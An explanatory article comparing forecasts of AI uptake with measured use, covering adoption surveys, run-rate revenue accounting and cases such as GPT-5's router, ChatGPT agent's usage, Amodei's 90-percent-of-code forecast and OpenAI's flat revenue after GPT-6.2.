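# How forecasts of AI uptake compare with actual use after major model releases

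## What counts as a forecast and what counts as uptake

AI companies release new flagship models every few months, and each release brings predictions about how widely people will use the model and what it will change. These predictions come from executives, investors, outside forecasters, and customers describing their own plans. Months or years later, statistical agencies, researchers and the AI companies publish figures for what people actually did. The predictions and the figures often concern different quantities, so any comparison has to start with definitions.

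*Uptake* is how much people and organizations use a released AI system, measured in users, firms, hours or spending. *Anticipated uptake* is a prediction of how much they will use it. Both differ from capability, because a model can pass a difficult exam on the day of its release and still be little used in most offices a year later. Companies first have to buy it, connect it to their files and change how they work. Economists call the spread of a technology through people and firms *diffusion*, and its speed has varied widely. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, points out that electricity went from 9 percent of manufacturing horsepower in 1909 to 53 percent in 1929, while the share of adults using social media rose from 5 percent to over 40 percent in the five years after 2005. A forecast of AI uptake based on electricity will therefore be very different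 from one based on social media.

If forecasts of AI uptake are too high, companies build data centers they cannot fill and employers cut jobs whose work the software does not take over. If they are too low, a flaw in a model reaches far more people than safety researchers had planned for, and governments write their rules after the technology is already in wide use. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary of research by Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels, says such predictions are worth checking because they could influence policy. A policymaker could mark down predictions that were always too high, but that does not work when the errors change direction from one measure to the next.

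### Who makes the predictions

A *launch claim* is what a company tells the public about a model's likely use or effects when it releases the model. Executives and marketing staff want customers, press coverage and investment, and they face few consequences if the claim turns out wrong. They also seldom attach a number or a date. Without these, a claim that a model will change how teams write software fits almost any outcome. A bold launch claim can also bring in the users it predicts, so it is partly advertising and partly a forecast.

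*Internal targets* are the numbers management sets for users, revenue or seats (paid accounts that an employer buys for its staff). Outsiders usually learn of them from leaks or investor documents. Managers may set a target high to push a sales team, or low to be sure of beating it in front of shareholders, and outsiders can't tell which from the number alone. Companies may also keep more than one. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had both a "base case" and an "optimistic case" for its 2025 revenue. A result between the two is a success or a disappointment depending on which one a commentator picks. The period covered also matters, because a short-term outlook from a company that tracks its sales daily is close to a measurement. Fortune (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic has also given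 investors a revenue outlook that ran only to the end of the following month.

Another kind of forecast is *respondents' expectations about themselves*. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to part of a sample of 1.2 million businesses. It asks whether the business uses AI now and whether it expects to within six months. Goldschlag compares these expectations with the figures for actual use six months later, which makes the survey a record of forecasts. The respondents gain nothing by being accurate, and some do not know what their colleagues are using. They may also understate or overstate their use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, suggests that the direction of this bias has changed. Early on, firms worried about security had reason to play down AI use, whereas senior leaders may now feel pressure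 to report it as a sign of efficiency.

Yes-or-no questions about future adoption can also misstate it even when every firm judges its own chances correctly. Suppose each of ten firms correctly thinks it has a 30 percent chance of adopting AI within six months. All ten may truthfully answer no, yet about three will adopt, so the expected share would be zero and the actual share about 30 percent. Expected and actual national shares can also match by luck, when firms that planned to adopt but didn't are offset by firms that adopted without planning to.

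*Independent forecasts with a resolution date* come from bank analysts, academics, research institutes and participants on forecasting platforms, where people post probabilities for questions that close on a fixed day. The forecaster names a quantity, a date and the source that will settle the question, such as the share of US firms reporting AI use in a given Census survey. These forecasts are the easiest kind to grade. The forecasters have a track record to protect, and platforms can score them using rules that reward honest probabilities. However, market research firms may have an incentive to publish dramatic numbers because they are easier to sell than dull ones.

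Some statements that look like forecasts should not be graded as forecasts. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, calculates that if revenue at the leading AI companies kept tripling every year, it would take about six years to reach the size of the whole world economy. The paper says this is not a reasonable forecast; the calculation shows how long the trend can last. The paper also argues that if revenue and capabilities both grow briskly for another year, AI will "eventually" be a trillion-dollar industry even if progress then stops. This is a prediction, but it is conditional and has no date, so nobody could ever show it to be wrong.

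### Measures of uptake, from access to output

The shallowest measure is *access*, which is how many people could use the system if they wanted to. For workplaces, one approximation is the share of workers whose employer has adopted AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta estimates this share by asking executives in its Survey of Business Uncertainty, and Allen treats the result as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work.

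The next measure is *any use*, and the *adoption rate* is the share of people or firms that report it in a stated period. The rate can vary widely with the unit of counting. Suppose one firm has 910 employees and nine others have 10 each. If only the large firm adopts AI and 200 of its people use it, the adoption rate can correctly be given as 10 percent of firms, 91 percent of firms weighted by employment, or 20 percent of workers. Actual US employment is also concentrated in larger firms. By Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of US firms but employ only about 27 percent of workers.

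"Using AI" can also mean different things. Goldschlag compares a business that needs AI to make what its customers pay for with one that has only automated its customer service. The Economic Innovation Group (2026) adds that some workers do not know they are using AI because it is built into specialized software, so they will answer no when asked whether they use it.

*Frequency* distinguishes people who tried a chatbot once from people who use it every day. Companies often publish *weekly active users*, the number of people who used a product at least once in a week. Survey researchers often report daily use too, and the reader has to check whether the percentage is of users or of everyone surveyed. If 40 percent of workers use AI and a quarter of those use it daily, then daily use is 25 percent of users and 10 percent of workers, and headlines may give either number.

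*Intensity of use* is how much adopters use AI, for example the share of their working hours in which they use it. Two firms with the same adoption rate can differ in intensity by a factor of ten or more.

*Spending* can fall even as use rises, because companies charge for many AI services by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. If the price per token halves and use rises by half, spending falls by a quarter. Spending may also come from a very small number of people. Allen raises the possibility that heavy use in a few areas such as software engineering could by itself justify the industry's investments, in which case the adoption rate would be a poor guide to revenue.

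The last measure is the *effect on output*, meaning whether a firm or a worker produces more per hour. Researchers can compute this from output or revenue data, or they can ask people how much they think they have gained, which gives a *perceived productivity gain*. The perceived gain may differ from the computed one.

The first few measures mostly nest inside one another, since daily users cannot outnumber users, and users should not outnumber those with access. (The exception is "shadow" use, where employees use AI tools without their managers' knowledge.) Nothing of the sort holds for spending or output, and this is how a single product can beat a forecast and miss it at the same time. Take an invented writing assistant whose maker forecasts the following for the end of its first year:

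| Measure | Forecast | Actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly active users | 1 million | 1.5 million | 50% above |
| Average use per user per week | 2 hours | 40 minutes | 67% below |
| Total hours of use per week | 2 million | 1 million | 50% below |
| Paying subscribers at $20 a month | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10% below |
| Monthly revenue | $2 million | $1.8 million | 10% below |

The company can truthfully say it beat its user forecast by 50%, but a skeptic could point out that the average user spent only half the expected time with the product. The most likely explanation is that the product attracted many casual users, who raised the user count and lowered the average time per user.

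### Level, growth and timing errors

Even when a forecast and an outcome measure the same quantity, the error can be stated in several ways. Suppose 10 percent of firms use AI today and a forecaster predicts 20 percent in a year. The actual figure is 15 percent after twelve months and reaches 20 percent after eighteen.

The *level error* compares actual use with the forecast at the forecast date. As a difference it is 15 − 20 = −5 percentage points. As a ratio it is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75, so use was a quarter below the forecast. The *error in growth* compares the changes from the starting point. The forecaster predicted a rise of 10 points, and the actual rise was 5, half as much. The *timing error* is how early or late use reached a stated level, relative to the forecast. Here use reached that level six months late.

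The same forecast error can seem small or large depending on how it is described. If a forecast said AI use would rise from 10 to 20 percent of firms and it reached 15 percent, "five points off" sounds like a near miss, while "half the predicted growth" sounds like a failure. If use reached 20 percent six months later, "right, but six months late" makes the forecast sound nearly correct. The error looks smaller still when calculated from the share of firms not using AI, which was 85 percent against a forecast of 80, an error of about 6 percent. These descriptions are all honest, so it helps to report the starting point, the forecast and the outcome together.

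It is useful to compare a forecast with a prediction of no change. Here, predicting no change would have given 10 percent, 5 points below the actual 15 percent, while the forecast of 20 percent was 5 points too high. By ratio the forecast was closer, since actual use was three quarters of the forecast but one and a half times the no-change prediction. Whether the forecast improved on predicting no change therefore depends on whether the level error is measured as a difference or a ratio.

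A timing error can't be measured until use reaches the forecast level. At month twelve nobody knew the delay would be six months, and if use had stalled at 15 percent, there would never have been a delay to report. An average of delays across many forecasts therefore leaves out the levels that use has not reached, so it understates how far uptake lagged behind the forecasts.

The level error caused by a delay depends on how fast the quantity grows. Suppose a forecaster draws the right curve but places it six months too early. If the quantity triples every year, the actual value at the forecast date will be about 58 percent of the forecast (1 ÷ √3). If it grows by 4 percentage points a year, the actual value will be 2 points below the forecast. Revenue at a young AI company can grow like the first case and adoption among ordinary businesses like the second, so two forecasters with the same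 timing error can have very different level errors.

### Run rate

Many predictions about AI companies concern revenue, and the headline figure is usually a *run rate*, or annualized revenue, which is recent revenue, usually about one month's, scaled up to a full year. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, multiplies its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13, according to a person The Information describes as having direct knowledge of its finances. Drawing on Anthropic's stock-market filing, Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based fees by 13, multiplies monthly subscription fees by 12, and adds the two.

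The scaling multiplies consumption fees from a 28-day window by 13, so it magnifies any one-off spending. If a company takes $100 million in consumption fees over 28 days and $50 million a month in subscriptions, its run rate is $1.3 billion plus $0.6 billion, or $1.9 billion. If one customer adds a $20 million project in the next window, the run rate rises by $260 million, although the company has earned only $20 million more. According to Ehsan, Anthropic warns in the filing that the figure can swing with holiday usage, does not replace revenue under standard accounting rules and is not a forecast.

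A growing company's year-end run rate is also higher than the revenue it booked that year, which matters when judging whether it met an annual target. Suppose monthly revenue is $100 million in January and rises by $10 million each month to $210 million in December. The run rate passes $2 billion in August and ends the year at $2.52 billion, but booked revenue for the year is $1.86 billion. If the company's target was $2 billion in annual revenue, it missed, even though a reporter could have written from August on that it was running above target.

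OpenAI and Anthropic both sell partly through cloud providers, which keep a cut, but they record some of these sales differently. If a customer pays $100 this way and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 in sales and a $20 expense (gross accounting), whereas on certain partner sales OpenAI records only its own share, $80 in this example (net accounting). The choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and has to deliver the product, the accounting professor Francine McKenna explains in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), and two companies with the same business model can legitimately choose differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traces a large restatement of OpenAI's run rate to this difference. Checking a forecast made on one basis against revenue reported on the other adds an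 error that comes from the accounting method.

### Changes in survey wording

Surveys have a similar problem when their questions change. Suppose 8 firms in 100 use AI to make their products, and a forecaster predicts that 10 will in a year's time. A year later 9 do, so the forecast was one point too high. But the statistical agency has meanwhile started asking about AI use for any purpose, and another 8 firms use it only for marketing or bookkeeping, so the new survey gives 17. Anyone who compares the old forecast with the new figure will wrongly conclude that the forecast was 7 points too low. The Census Bureau widened its own question in much this way in November 2025. A Census economist objected to the change and, in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, complains of losing the ability to track the 2023–2025 trend.

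Smaller differences between surveys matter too. In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Alexander Bick and four other economists note that the main European survey lists eight specific AI technologies, while the American one uses a single general question with a few examples. They suspect that the general question misses some use, presumably because a list reminds people of tools they might not otherwise think of. Allen suggests that firms used to the older, stricter Census question may also still read the new one as covering only substantial use.

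An agency that changes its survey question can keep old forecasts roughly comparable by asking a random half of its sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few rounds. The gap between the halves gives a factor for converting old forecasts to the new scale. The factor will become outdated if firms adopt AI in marketing and bookkeeping faster than in production.

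## Flagship launches: what was claimed and what followed

Journalists and investors routinely check launch claims by measuring uptake shortly before a release and again some time after it, then attributing the difference to the model. With AI products, other things that affect use have usually changed in between, so the difference can't be attributed to the model alone.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. ChatGPT had about 680 million weekly users that July, according to The Information, and more than 800 million by December, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 AI model after ‘code red’ to counter Google competition*. That gain of at least 120 million doesn't measure GPT-5's effect, because ChatGPT was already growing before August. If it had been adding 30 million weekly users a month (an invented figure), it would have gained 150 million over five months without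 any new model, and a gain of 120 million would be a shortfall of 30 million. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, which relays company data obtained by The Information, reports that growth did slow that fall, after a user backlash against GPT-5 and as competition increased. The user count alone isn't enough to determine how much each cause contributed to the slowdown.

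Rival launches cause a further problem, because companies respond to them. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared an internal "code red", paused side projects and hurried out GPT-5.2 in December. OpenAI had already replaced GPT-5 as its newest model after about three months, releasing GPT-5.1 on November 12, a few days before Gemini 3. A comparison of July with December therefore includes the effects of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 as well as GPT-5.

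Price changes can push use and revenue in opposite directions, as in the token price example in the previous section. Use also varies by season, so a model released in August benefits from students returning to class in September, regardless of its quality. Comparing with the same months a year earlier removes some of this seasonal effect, but year-earlier figures are a poor baseline for a product that is growing very fast.

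Computing capacity also limits how much a new model is used. In the week after GPT-5's release, Altman warned of a severe shortage of computing power, The Decoder (2025) reported. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reports that OpenAI planned first to give paying ChatGPT users more usage, then to meet demand from existing customers of its API (the service through which developers build on the models), and then to improve quality for free users. While a company is rationing, its usage figures reflect how many chips it has rather than how much people would have used the model.

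To estimate a launch's effect, economists would normally use a rival that released nothing in the same weeks as a comparison group and subtract its change in users. With AI companies this tends to overstate the effect. If 5 million people leave one chatbot for another after a launch, the first loses 5 million and the second gains 5 million, so the subtraction gives an effect of 10 million.

A single launch can still show that a claim with a number and a date was wrong, or rule out a proposed cause that came after its supposed effect. But it cannot show how large forecasting errors typically are, partly because the launches that outsiders hear most about are not a random sample. Employees have more reason to leak a missed target than one the company met comfortably.

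### GPT-5 and the reasoning models that few people used

OpenAI made large claims for GPT-5 but did not predict how many people would use it, how often, or by when. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told reporters that using the model was like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic". The company promised "the best answer, every time" from one system, so that users would no longer have to choose from a long list of models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025), written for business customers, described the model as a major step toward putting intelligence at the center of every business, and mentioned that 5 million people already had paid business accounts.

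Many people disliked GPT-5 at first. OpenAI had withdrawn the older models without warning, and users complained on Reddit that GPT-5 lacked the personality of GPT-4o. The next day Altman said that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025). GPT-5 also came with a router, software that decides whether each question goes to a fast model or to a slower *reasoning model*, which works through intermediate steps before answering. Altman wrote that the router was out of action for part of launch day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, so early reactions partly reflected an outage. Willison (2025), a programmer with a widely read blog on AI, reproduced the post, in which Altman also promised to double the Plus plan's usage limits.

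On August 10 Altman published usage figures, which Willison also quotes. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of Plus users from 7 percent to 24 percent. Fast Company (2025) argued from these figures that the reception was very different from what OpenAI expected because most people had never used AI to its fullest extent.

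The Plus figure is better evidence of how people used reasoning models when they had access to them. Plus subscribers were already paying for a product that included reasoning models such as o3, and on a typical day 93 percent of them did not use one. For free users, the figure from before GPT-5 may reflect a lack of access, since Fortune described GPT-5 as the first reasoning model they had been given. Both figures are daily shares, which can be low even if everyone uses reasoning models occasionally. If every Plus subscriber used ChatGPT daily and a reasoning model once a fortnight, the daily share would be about 7 percent. Altman's numbers therefore show that few subscribers used reasoning models on a given day, but not how many had tried one.

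The rise after launch is harder to interpret because OpenAI had changed how reasoning models were selected. Before August 7, a Plus user had to know that o3 existed and select it. Afterwards, the router could select a reasoning model for them. Reasoning models had been available for months, but their use more than tripled within three days of the change. This suggests that having to choose from a menu had been holding use down. It is much weaker evidence about whether people wanted longer, slower answers.

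The answer seems to have been no for many of them. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped routing questions automatically to reasoning models for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan. OpenAI cited user feedback, and The Decoder, drawing on a WIRED report, gives two more reasons. Reasoning models cost more to run, and a person familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily users, because a reasoning model can take minutes to answer a hard question. In August 2026 OpenAI gave free users a "Think" button for harder questions, which let them choose for themselves again. A forecaster who had treated the jump to 7 percent as the start of a trend would have been extrapolating from a setting that OpenAI switched off four months later.

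### The year of agents

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps by itself, such as finding and booking a hotel, where a chatbot would only give advice. In January 2025 Altman wrote in a blog post that OpenAI believed "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Marginal Revolution's *The Intelligence Revolution* (2025) reprinted the passage, and Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025) made it the main story, noting that Altman had not given it prominence.

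The sentence is hard to grade because "may" allows for nothing happening, and "the first" agents could be a handful at one company. But "materially" changing the output of companies is a high bar, and Altman did not say how many companies he meant. Other OpenAI executives were more concrete. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport recalls that Kevin Weil, then the chief product officer, said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT started doing things in the real world for its users, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

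OpenAI did release products to do this. Operator, which could use a web browser, came out in January 2025, and its successor, ChatGPT agent, followed in July. The Information reported that OpenAI had wanted 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users to use ChatGPT agent, and that it fell well short:

| | Weekly users of ChatGPT agent | Share of the 35 million paying users | Share of all 680 million weekly users |
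|---|---|---|---|
| Internal goal | about 68 million | more than all of them | 10% |
| Peak, around launch | 4 million | 11% | 0.6% |
| A few months later | under 1 million | under 3% | under 0.15% |

The 10 percent goal is strange because OpenAI offered ChatGPT agent to paying subscribers, who made up only about 5 percent of weekly users. The product could not have reached 10 percent of all weekly users even if every subscriber had used it every week. Either managers planned to open it to free users, or the goal concerned only subscribers, in which case the product met it at launch and later fell short of it. The reported facts fit both readings. The level error is very large if the goal covered all users, and was briefly zero if it covered only subscribers.

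Use of ChatGPT agent peaked at launch, when curious subscribers were trying it out. A before-and-after comparison done that month would have made it look like a success, with a ninth of its potential market using it. OpenAI halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents to $1.4 billion, which implies an original forecast of about $2.8 billion.

A person with knowledge of the effort told The Information that people did not quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some users did not know the agent existed, and that it had problems with speed, reliability and security. It also criticizes the name, since ChatGPT could already browse the web and write code without the "agent" label. A faster and more reliable model would fix some of these problems, but better marketing or a narrower product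 might have done more for users who could not think of a use for the agent. OpenAI moved toward narrower products, such as a shopping assistant.

Agents later found a large audience, mostly among people who write software. The Next Web (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 5 million weekly users at the end of May 2026, about ten months after ChatGPT agent had peaked at 4 million. Codex reached 6 million on July 12 and roughly 8 million a few days later. By July 21 OpenAI was claiming about 10 million for Codex combined with ChatGPT Work, an agent that operates across a person's apps and files. More than a million people were using Codex for something other than software. The count is OpenAI's own estimate of weekly users, not of paying customers or completed tasks.

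This looks like a timing error of under a year if the measure is the number of people using an OpenAI agent. But the shortfall against the original goal of 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users has hardly narrowed. ChatGPT was approaching 1 billion weekly users in July 2026, according to PYMNTS, so 10 million agent users would be about 1 percent of them. Weil's examples of paperwork and hotel rooms have also fared worse than coding, which he did not mention in those remarks.

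### Ninety percent of the code

At a Council on Foreign Relations event on March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a forecast that outsiders could check more easily. He said he thought that "in three to six months" the world would reach the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the main design decisions and judge whether the result was secure.

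The 90 percent forecast therefore came due between June 10 and September 10, 2025, and the weaker "may" forecast on March 10, 2026. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. The Information checked the forecast in September, as its deadline passed, and took it to mean all code. Amodei's later remarks were about Anthropic. In September 2025 he said Claude models wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code there. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" at Anthropic and some of its customers. When Benioff pressed him, he said it was true on many teams but not uniformly.

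Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* graded the forecast a little over seven months after Amodei made it. Redwood, an AI safety organization, gave him the benefit of the doubt and considered only Anthropic. It estimated that AI was writing about 50 percent of the lines that Anthropic's engineers merged into shared code, with a minority of teams at around 90 percent. The overall share was probably closer to 90 percent if one also counts scripts that people run once and throw away. Redwood's evidence included private conversations with Anthropic staff, so outsiders cannot check it, but no better estimate was public at the time.

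For merged code, the actual figure in October 2025 was about 40 percentage points below the forecast, or 0.56 times the forecast level. Redwood expected the 90 percent mark to be reached between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the forecast.

In late January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote that AI had written all of his own code for more than two months and "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company, Fortune (2026) reported. If he was right, the 90 percent forecast, which Amodei had made with confidence, came true at Anthropic at most about four and a half months late, within the range Redwood had given. His vaguer, hedged forecast of essentially all code within twelve months would then have come true about six weeks early.

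Cherny's statement deserves some caution because he was talking about his own product, in a post on X, and did not say which code he counted. Redwood had already examined one such claim, made by an Anthropic employee at a conference in 2025, that AI wrote 90 percent of the company's code, and judged it false. But a claim of 50 percent in October and nearly 100 percent in January is not implausible, as Cherny was describing a change in his own work that had begun around November. Redwood thought the forecast looked substantially worse for the software industry as a whole. Anthropic's engineers are far from typical, since they build Claude and have a strong incentive to use it as much as possible.

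Even a correct forecast of AI's share of code would not have shown how much faster software gets written. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. With AI she now produces 200, of which the AI writes 180, and she spends the rest of the day describing tasks and reviewing the results. The AI's share is 90 percent and her output has doubled. A reader who assumed that she still wrote 100 lines herself would expect output to rise tenfold. Redwood guessed that the gain at a 90 percent share would be below twofold, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that is worth little. A commenter on the post expected a gain of at least fourfold, arguing that engineers at good companies answer for whatever they merge, so low-value code should not get through. Experiments on developers' speed have since tested such guesses.

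One miss of this kind is weak evidence about a forecaster. Redwood's author interpreted Amodei as giving about a 65 percent chance that AI would reach the mark within six months. He estimated that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by "a little over 1 bit", meaning the outcome was slightly more than twice as likely under his forecast as under Amodei's. That is enough to shift an opinion a little, but it would take several such results to justify ignoring what Amodei says about timing. The author was more bothered that Amodei had declared the prediction true.

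Amodei made a new forecast at Davos in January 2026, saying the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most of what software engineers do. The forecast covers the whole job, not only writing code, and its window ends in January 2027.

### GPT-6.2 and a flat two months

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, 2026, in two versions, Astra for demanding projects and Sol for everyday work. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, notes that both were available the same day in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. The launch claims were mostly about quality for the money. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, so users can do more within their limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that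 Astra scored 5.2 points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

On December 3 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's internal outlook. The sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) notes that several early testers had publicly criticized the model. One "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he was impressed by how well GPT-6.2 could operate a computer.

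The dozens of articles about OpenAI's revenue shortfall rest on a single report in the *Journal*. A Korean account by 박 (2026), *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, says only one of the *Journal*'s sources gave the figure of 20 percent below the internal target for November. The September figure is better supported. A Chinese report by 杨 (2026), *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*, says OpenAI itself gave a run rate of about $50 billion for the end of September on a call, and cites Bloomberg for third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, up nearly 50 percent on the second quarter.

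If $50 billion is 20 percent below the outlook, the outlook was about $62.5 billion. It is unclear whether OpenAI expected to reach that by the end of November or the end of the quarter. November would fit its year-end target of $70 billion, provided both figures use the same accounting, because steady growth from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would reach about $62.6 billion by the end of November. In that case, OpenAI was planning for 40 percent growth over the quarter, somewhat less than it had just achieved.

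The contrast with the third quarter is real but smaller than it sounds, because the 50 percent is growth in quarterly revenue, while the flat figure compares run rates at two dates. If OpenAI's run rate stays at $50 billion until the end of December, the company will book about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25 percent more than in the third, even though its run rate stopped growing in September.

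The new model could not have caused most of the flat period, which covers the 61 days of October and November, because GPT-6.2 was on sale for only the last 14. The sources may have meant only that OpenAI's plan had counted on a strong release to lift sales late in the quarter. But under the four-week method described earlier, the end-of-November figure is based on sales from November 3 onward, and half of that period came before the launch. For the run rate to have reached $62.5 billion with sales otherwise flat, daily revenue would have had to jump by 50 percent on launch day and stay there, which hardly any planner would have assumed. The method of calculation is uncertain, because OpenAI declined to explain it to Fortune. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes a version that adds subscription income for a month or quarter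 to a projection of a year's usage fees. If the window is as long as a quarter, a smaller share of it falls after the launch.

*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that the model launched on September 3 to a limited set of organizations, with paying customers to follow within days. It was on sale for at most four weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, so it cannot account for much of the 50 percent growth in revenue. It may have done more to raise OpenAI's run rate at the end of September, which did not rise after that.

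Price is the most underrated explanation. OpenAI set Astra's token prices 20 percent below those of GPT-6 Astra, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and cut the price of cached input (text that the model has recently processed) by 60 percent. Customers who moved to the new Astra had to buy 25 percent more tokens for OpenAI to earn the same revenue from them. Efficiency gains can also reduce revenue. If the saving on Agents' Last Exam carried over to ordinary work, a customer who had been paying $300 a month would pay under $100 for the same tasks, and would need to give Astra more than three times as much work for OpenAI's revenue to recover. A launch claim of lower cost can therefore be accurate and still reduce the revenue that investors use to judge the launch. The price cut applied only for the last two weeks of November, though.

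Spending habits suggest slower-acting causes. According to 박, neither consumers nor businesses raised their spending as much as OpenAI had hoped. Most consumers pay a flat monthly fee, so a better model earns OpenAI more from them only if it attracts new subscribers, persuades people to upgrade or stops them from leaving. According to OpenAI, Sol let users complete more tasks on the same plan, which gives them less reason to upgrade. Among businesses, Forlini points to Anthropic's strength. She also mentions Google's well-received Neon model and Amazon's Ergo, but Neon came out only in late November and Ergo in December, so they matter more for the coming months than for these two.

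OpenAI replied that it was "still in the very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential. It said that advertising was growing rapidly, that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity, and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. The doubling came before the flat period began, so it does not rebut the report. Advertising brings in an annualized $3 billion, according to 박, or about 6 percent of the total. If it grew in October and November while the total stayed flat, revenue from everything else must have fallen slightly, unless the growth was too small to show in the rounded total of "about $50 billion".

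If OpenAI still uses a four-week window, the first run rate based only on weeks after the launch will cover November 17 to December 14. Token volumes for the same weeks would show whether customers were using GPT-6.2 less than OpenAI expected or only paying less for it.

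## Company targets for users, seats and revenue

The internal outlook that OpenAI missed in November 2026 covered only a few months. AI companies also set targets a year or more in advance, because they have to persuade investors and order computing capacity long before they need it. Unlike most launch claims, these targets usually include a number and a date. The table compares targets at OpenAI and Anthropic with the results, and includes one from Salesforce, which sells customer relationship management software. It compares run rates only with run rates, and booked revenue only with booked revenue.

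| Target | Date set | Actual | Level error | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by end of 2025 | Not public | 800–900 million | 10–20% below | About 7–9 months late |
| OpenAI: monthly sales targets, early 2026 | Not public | Several missed | Below, amounts not public | Not public |
| OpenAI: business revenue level with consumer revenue by end of 2026 | Not public | Ahead by mid-August 2026 | Due December 31 | At least 4 months early |
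| OpenAI: $70 billion run rate by end of 2026 | By October 2026 | About $50 billion at end of November | Due December 31 | Due December 31 |
| Anthropic: $9 billion run rate by end of 2025 | By October 2025 | About $9 billion | About zero | On time |
| Anthropic: $20 billion (base) to $26 billion (best case) run rate by end of 2026 | By October 2025 | $81 billion at end of October | 4.1 and 3.1 times the target, two months before the date | About 9 months early |
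| Anthropic: $4.7 billion booked in 2025 (optimistic case) | Summer 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | About 2% below | None |
| Anthropic: $15.2 billion booked in 2026 (optimistic case) | Summer 2025 | $33.2 billion in nine months | At least 2.2 times the target | About 6 months early |
| Anthropic: $70 billion booked in 2028 (optimistic case) | Summer 2025 | Due end of 2028 | Due end of 2028 | Due end of 2028 |
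| Salesforce: 1 billion AI agents by end of 2025 | September 2024 | 18,500 deals by late 2025 | Units differ | Units differ |

### One billion weekly users

OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly active ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). ChatGPT had more than 800 million in December. EMARKETER's *OpenAI falls short of financial targets as competitors chip away at share* cites an OpenAI blog post for a figure of about 900 million on February 27, 2026, so the year-end number was probably between the two.

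The miss is larger when measured by growth. ChatGPT had about 680 million weekly users in July 2025, so it needed another 320 million to reach 1 billion by the end of the year. It gained between 120 and 220 million, roughly 40 to 70 percent of the growth it needed.

ChatGPT was still approaching one billion weekly users in July 2026. On September 29, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all. If both figures cover the same products, OpenAI gained over 200 million users in under three months, a sharp acceleration from the less than 100 million it gained between late February and July. The September figure may instead include products that the July figure left out. In either case, ChatGPT almost certainly passed one billion by the end of September, because it was already close in July.

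Free users bring in little money, but the number of paying OpenAI subscribers has grown faster than the number of weekly users. The Information reported 35 million subscribers for mid-2025, and EMARKETER gives 50 million for early 2026, a rise of 43 percent. Weekly users rose by about 32 percent. Fewer than 6 percent of users pay, and Bloomberg Law mentions that OpenAI has trouble keeping subscribers.

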